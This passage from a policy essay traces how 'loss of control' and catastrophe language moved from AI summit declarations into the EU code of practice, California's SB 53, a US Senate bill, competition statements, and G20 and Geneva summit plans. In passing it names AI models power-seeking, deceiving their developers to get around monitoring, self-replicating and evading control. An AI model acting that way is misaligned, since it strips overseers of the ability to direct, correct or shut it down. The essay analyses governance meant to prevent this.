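EU officials have a working definition of loss of control, and California's legislators have written a number of casualties into their definition of catastrophic risk. For loss of control, a defender of the summits could say with some justification that the language missing from the declarations moved to documents where it is more useful, because one phrase can be traced from the Bletchley Declaration into EU law. On catastrophe and market concentration, lawmakers and competition authorities mostly wrote their own language.

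| Document | Wording | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | People "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Companies that sign it; others must meet the AI Act's duties another way |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Names preventing loss of control as a principle | Nobody directly |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
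| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill | "Loss-of-control scenario" | Nobody, unless Congress passes it |
| US, UK and EU competition statement, July 2024 | "Concentrated control of key inputs" | Nobody; each authority applies its existing law |

### Loss of control in European and Chinese documents

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. One of the Act's recitals, which give reasons for the law but impose no duties, lists the dangers of the most capable models. It refers to "international approaches" and repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control" word for word. It also includes the G7 code's items on self-copying models and on a chain reaction. The phrases that carried over into the Act were the mild ones that governments had already accepted.

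The blunter language returned a year later in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which lists power-seeking, deception and self-replication among the possible sources of loss of control. Power-seeking was in the UK's draft for Bletchley but not in the adopted text. Independent experts, including Bengio, chaired the groups that wrote the code. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reported at the time that EU governments assessed the finished code. The governments did not negotiate it line by line.

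The code's safety chapter applies only to companies whose models carry "systemic risk" under the AI Act. Its drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such companies, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Loss of control is one of four risks that these companies must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. If the risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it and assess it again. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. The Commission can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

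No declaration gave an official comparable power. The companies still have a lot of discretion because they propose their own criteria for acceptable risk, much as they did in their Seoul pledge, but the Commission can now challenge those criteria.

China's framework is a guidance document from a national standards committee and creates no penalties. The official English translation of the first version, from September 2024, warned of AI "attempting to seize control from humans", which is stronger than the sentence the UK drafted for Bletchley. Version 2.0 added preventing loss of control to the framework's principles. By October 2024, Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had both publicly called for measures to prevent the loss of human control, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

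Chinese regulators can turn the framework into technical standards, so it may matter more than its legal status suggests. It also adds to the evidence that Beijing does not object to the idea itself, even if its diplomats objected to particular summit texts.

### Catastrophe with a number attached

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The law therefore includes loss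 of control among the ways a catastrophe can happen, a connection that governments never made explicitly in a declaration.

These numbers are small for a catastrophe. The Bletchley signatories did not say how much harm they meant, but the scientists at the international dialogues were writing about all of humanity. California law puts 51 serious injuries in the same category as human extinction. The exact figure is also somewhat arbitrary, since a bill passed by New York's legislature in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 people.

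California's law places the most duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes part of the companies' voluntary Seoul pledge mandatory, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. These incidents include a "loss of control" that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The reporting duty serves part of the same purpose as the scientific panel's early-warning role, which UN negotiators deleted from the Global Digital Compact, but the warnings go to state officials.

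Some of the people involved had also taken part in the summits. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who chaired a roundtable at Bletchley, co-led the expert group whose 2025 report on frontier AI informed SB 53. Ideas from the summits could plausibly have reached California this way, but the summits had no definition for California to copy.

At the federal level there are only proposals. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Their bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" to include a system that subverts oversight or shutdown, and also one that merely behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, this would cover a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing. In December 2026 Transformer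 described three newer proposals that would each let a regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models.

### Competition authorities on market concentration

On 23 July 2024, the European Commission, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the US Justice Department and the US Federal Trade Commission issued a joint statement on competition in generative AI. Their first concern was "concentrated control of key inputs", meaning specialised chips, computing power, large amounts of data and technical expertise. They also warned that large digital companies could extend their existing power into AI, and that partnerships and investments could let them steer a market without buying their rivals.

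The authorities' statement comes close to the full idea of market concentration and is much more specific than the phrases in the Compact and the Paris statement. No adopted text had yet mentioned the subject, so the language did not come from a declaration. The authorities' statement did not bind any company, and the authorities stressed that each of them would make its own decisions under its own law.

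The decisions that followed were mostly cautious. Between September 2024 and March 2025, the CMA looked at Microsoft's arrangements with Inflection and OpenAI and at Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic, but opened no in-depth investigations. Federal Trade Commission staff reported in January 2025 that such partnerships could limit other developers' access to computing power and talent. By the end of that month, three of the four officials who had signed the joint statement were out of office. In December 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Meta was shutting rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp.

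A US court went further in September 2025, when a federal judge barred Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine and its Gemini AI app. The Justice Department had brought the case in 2020 over search. Competition law already had tests for monopoly, so the judge did not need a new definition of concentration in AI. Market concentration was thus the idea that depended least on summit declarations, at least where competition authorities are strong. Most of the developing countries that supported the Compact's clause on market power lack an authority that could bring such a case against Google.

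### Why laws need definitions

A company that faces a fine will hire lawyers to argue that the rule does not cover it. If California had only required developers to prevent "serious, even catastrophic, harm", as the Bletchley wording might suggest, a court would have had to decide what that meant after something had gone wrong. Developers also need to know beforehand what to test for, and the figure of 50 people gives them a definite threshold, although the exact number is arbitrary.

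If a draft declaration set a threshold of 50 deaths, every delegation would have to accept or reject it, and some would ask why 49 deaths in their country did not count. Diplomats can avoid that argument by using the word "catastrophic" instead. Legislatures need only a majority, so they can set a number even when some members object.

Precise definitions can miss dangerous models. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) discusses conditions for relaxing a future AI treaty and finds that conditions that are easy to verify tend to measure the danger less accurately. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations has the same problem. Anyone with the training records can check it, but better data and algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same computing, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. California's legislators seem to have expected this,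 because they told a state agency to review the definitions every year from 2027.

### Countries outside the definitions

The objection that the risk language moved into EU and California rules is weakest for countries that had no part in writing those rules. Kenyan regulators could not vote on either definition, and they have no right to see the incident reports that developers send to California. Kenya did have a say, however small, when its ministers endorsed the Seoul statement's passage on models that evade oversight.

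Such countries still get some benefit. A developer that tests a model for loss of control to satisfy the European Commission will usually sell the same model in Kenya, where the test is just as valid. But European officials decide which risks take priority, and they might not choose the ones that matter most to a country with weaker hospitals or a less secure power grid.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, argues that national rules cannot easily constrain a technology that crosses borders, and that no country can avoid its effects. It calls for a system centred on the UN, which Beijing also prefers. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, see a risk that competing regimes led by the G7 and China will split technical standards. One bloc might then not recognise a loss-of-control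 test that a company had passed in the other.

The EU code's definitions may be useful internationally if governments suddenly want an agreement. Chatham House (2026) argues that rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis, such as a financial failure or the loss of control over an AI system, citing the Chernobyl disaster as a precedent. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl. They could move that fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already drawn up guidelines on what countries should report. Negotiators could use the EU code in the same way after an AI accident. Waiting for an accident would still be a bad plan, since a severe enough loss of control might make negotiation impossible.

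### The G20 and the "Manchester Compact"

Leaders have occasionally endorsed narrow language about human control. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, credits unofficial dialogues among experts with informing official talks. Experts in some of these dialogues warned about loss of control.

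A year later, at the G20 summit in Johannesburg, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for a global compact on AI under which "ultimate responsibility for decision-making must always remain with human beings", Deccan Herald reported. The principle concerns who answers for a decision, and accepting it does not require believing that an AI system could escape. But it does not appear in the declaration from the summit that Modi's own government hosted three months later.

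The United States took over the G20 presidency for 2026 with the opposite aim. Before a technology meeting in North Carolina in September, a White House official said Washington would ask members not to create new institutions for governing AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). Canada signalled it would argue for a balance with public safety. The meeting produced a pledge, the G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), with a blank space for the signatory's name. The pledge is about training and hiring workers, and it uses the word "risk" only in the phrase "risk-based approaches".

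The UK has proposed something very different for its own presidency in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had already said in September that Britain would try to broker a global agreement, Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. On 30 November Burnham gave it a name, the "Manchester Compact", and a central principle, that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

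- AI does what people want, and "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in"
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good and kept from bad actors

The first of these covers much the same ground as the EU's definition, in language plain enough for a head of government to use on television. It states the aim rather than the danger, which should make it easier to accept. None of the four mentions market concentration or uses the word "catastrophic".

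Burnham described the danger more bluntly in person, telling a parliamentary committee about a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute's staff believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that the institute found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. If the compact follows the pattern of the earlier texts, the letter may contain warnings that the leaders leave out.

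The UK had published these principles but no draft by 5 December. The institute was due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 leaders met in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and the UK's leaders' summit is planned for November 2027. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. The UK also has no statutory definition of loss of control yet.

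As host, the UK will write the first draft, but the G20 normally works by consensus, so the UK cannot simply publish the text and see who signs. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. The United States looks harder to persuade. President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted his position with Xi's. A week later Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and instead announced a voluntary accord with six American technology companies (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026).

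Other countries could adopt a compact without the United States, as the other G20 members did with a declaration in Johannesburg when it boycotted the summit. But most of the leading AI companies are American, so such a compact would have a large gap. The UK may do better by not proposing a new institution, since that is what American officials have objected to most clearly. The sentence that humans must retain control might then survive, though independent checks would be the guardrail most likely to be qualified with "as appropriate".

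### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next AI summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, five months before the G20 leaders meet. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and the two priorities as prosperity for all and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". The word "safe", which was absent from the New Delhi declaration, here describes how people use AI. That wording leaves out dangers that arise before anyone uses a model, such as a model copying itself out of a laboratory during testing.

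Swiss officials have so far named other threats. Speaking in July 2026 for a coalition of about forty countries that promotes online freedom, the minister responsible, Albert Rösti, listed arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that Rösti also wanted developing countries to take part in AI. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, the Swiss ambassador Schneider promised to build on the outcomes of all four earlier summits. Supporters of the Bletchley and Seoul warnings could cite that promise to bring them back, though a negotiator could as easily cite it to build on New Delhi.

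The government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who led CERN until 2025, in charge of carrying out its plans. It has also ruled that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political outcomes. The main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs, so the hosts depend less on company money than they might for a more expensive event.

Experts have already begun to contribute. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) is intended to inform the planning and draws on a roundtable and 55 written submissions. The comments were collected on condition that nobody would be named, so outsiders may never learn whether anyone asked for a passage on loss of control.
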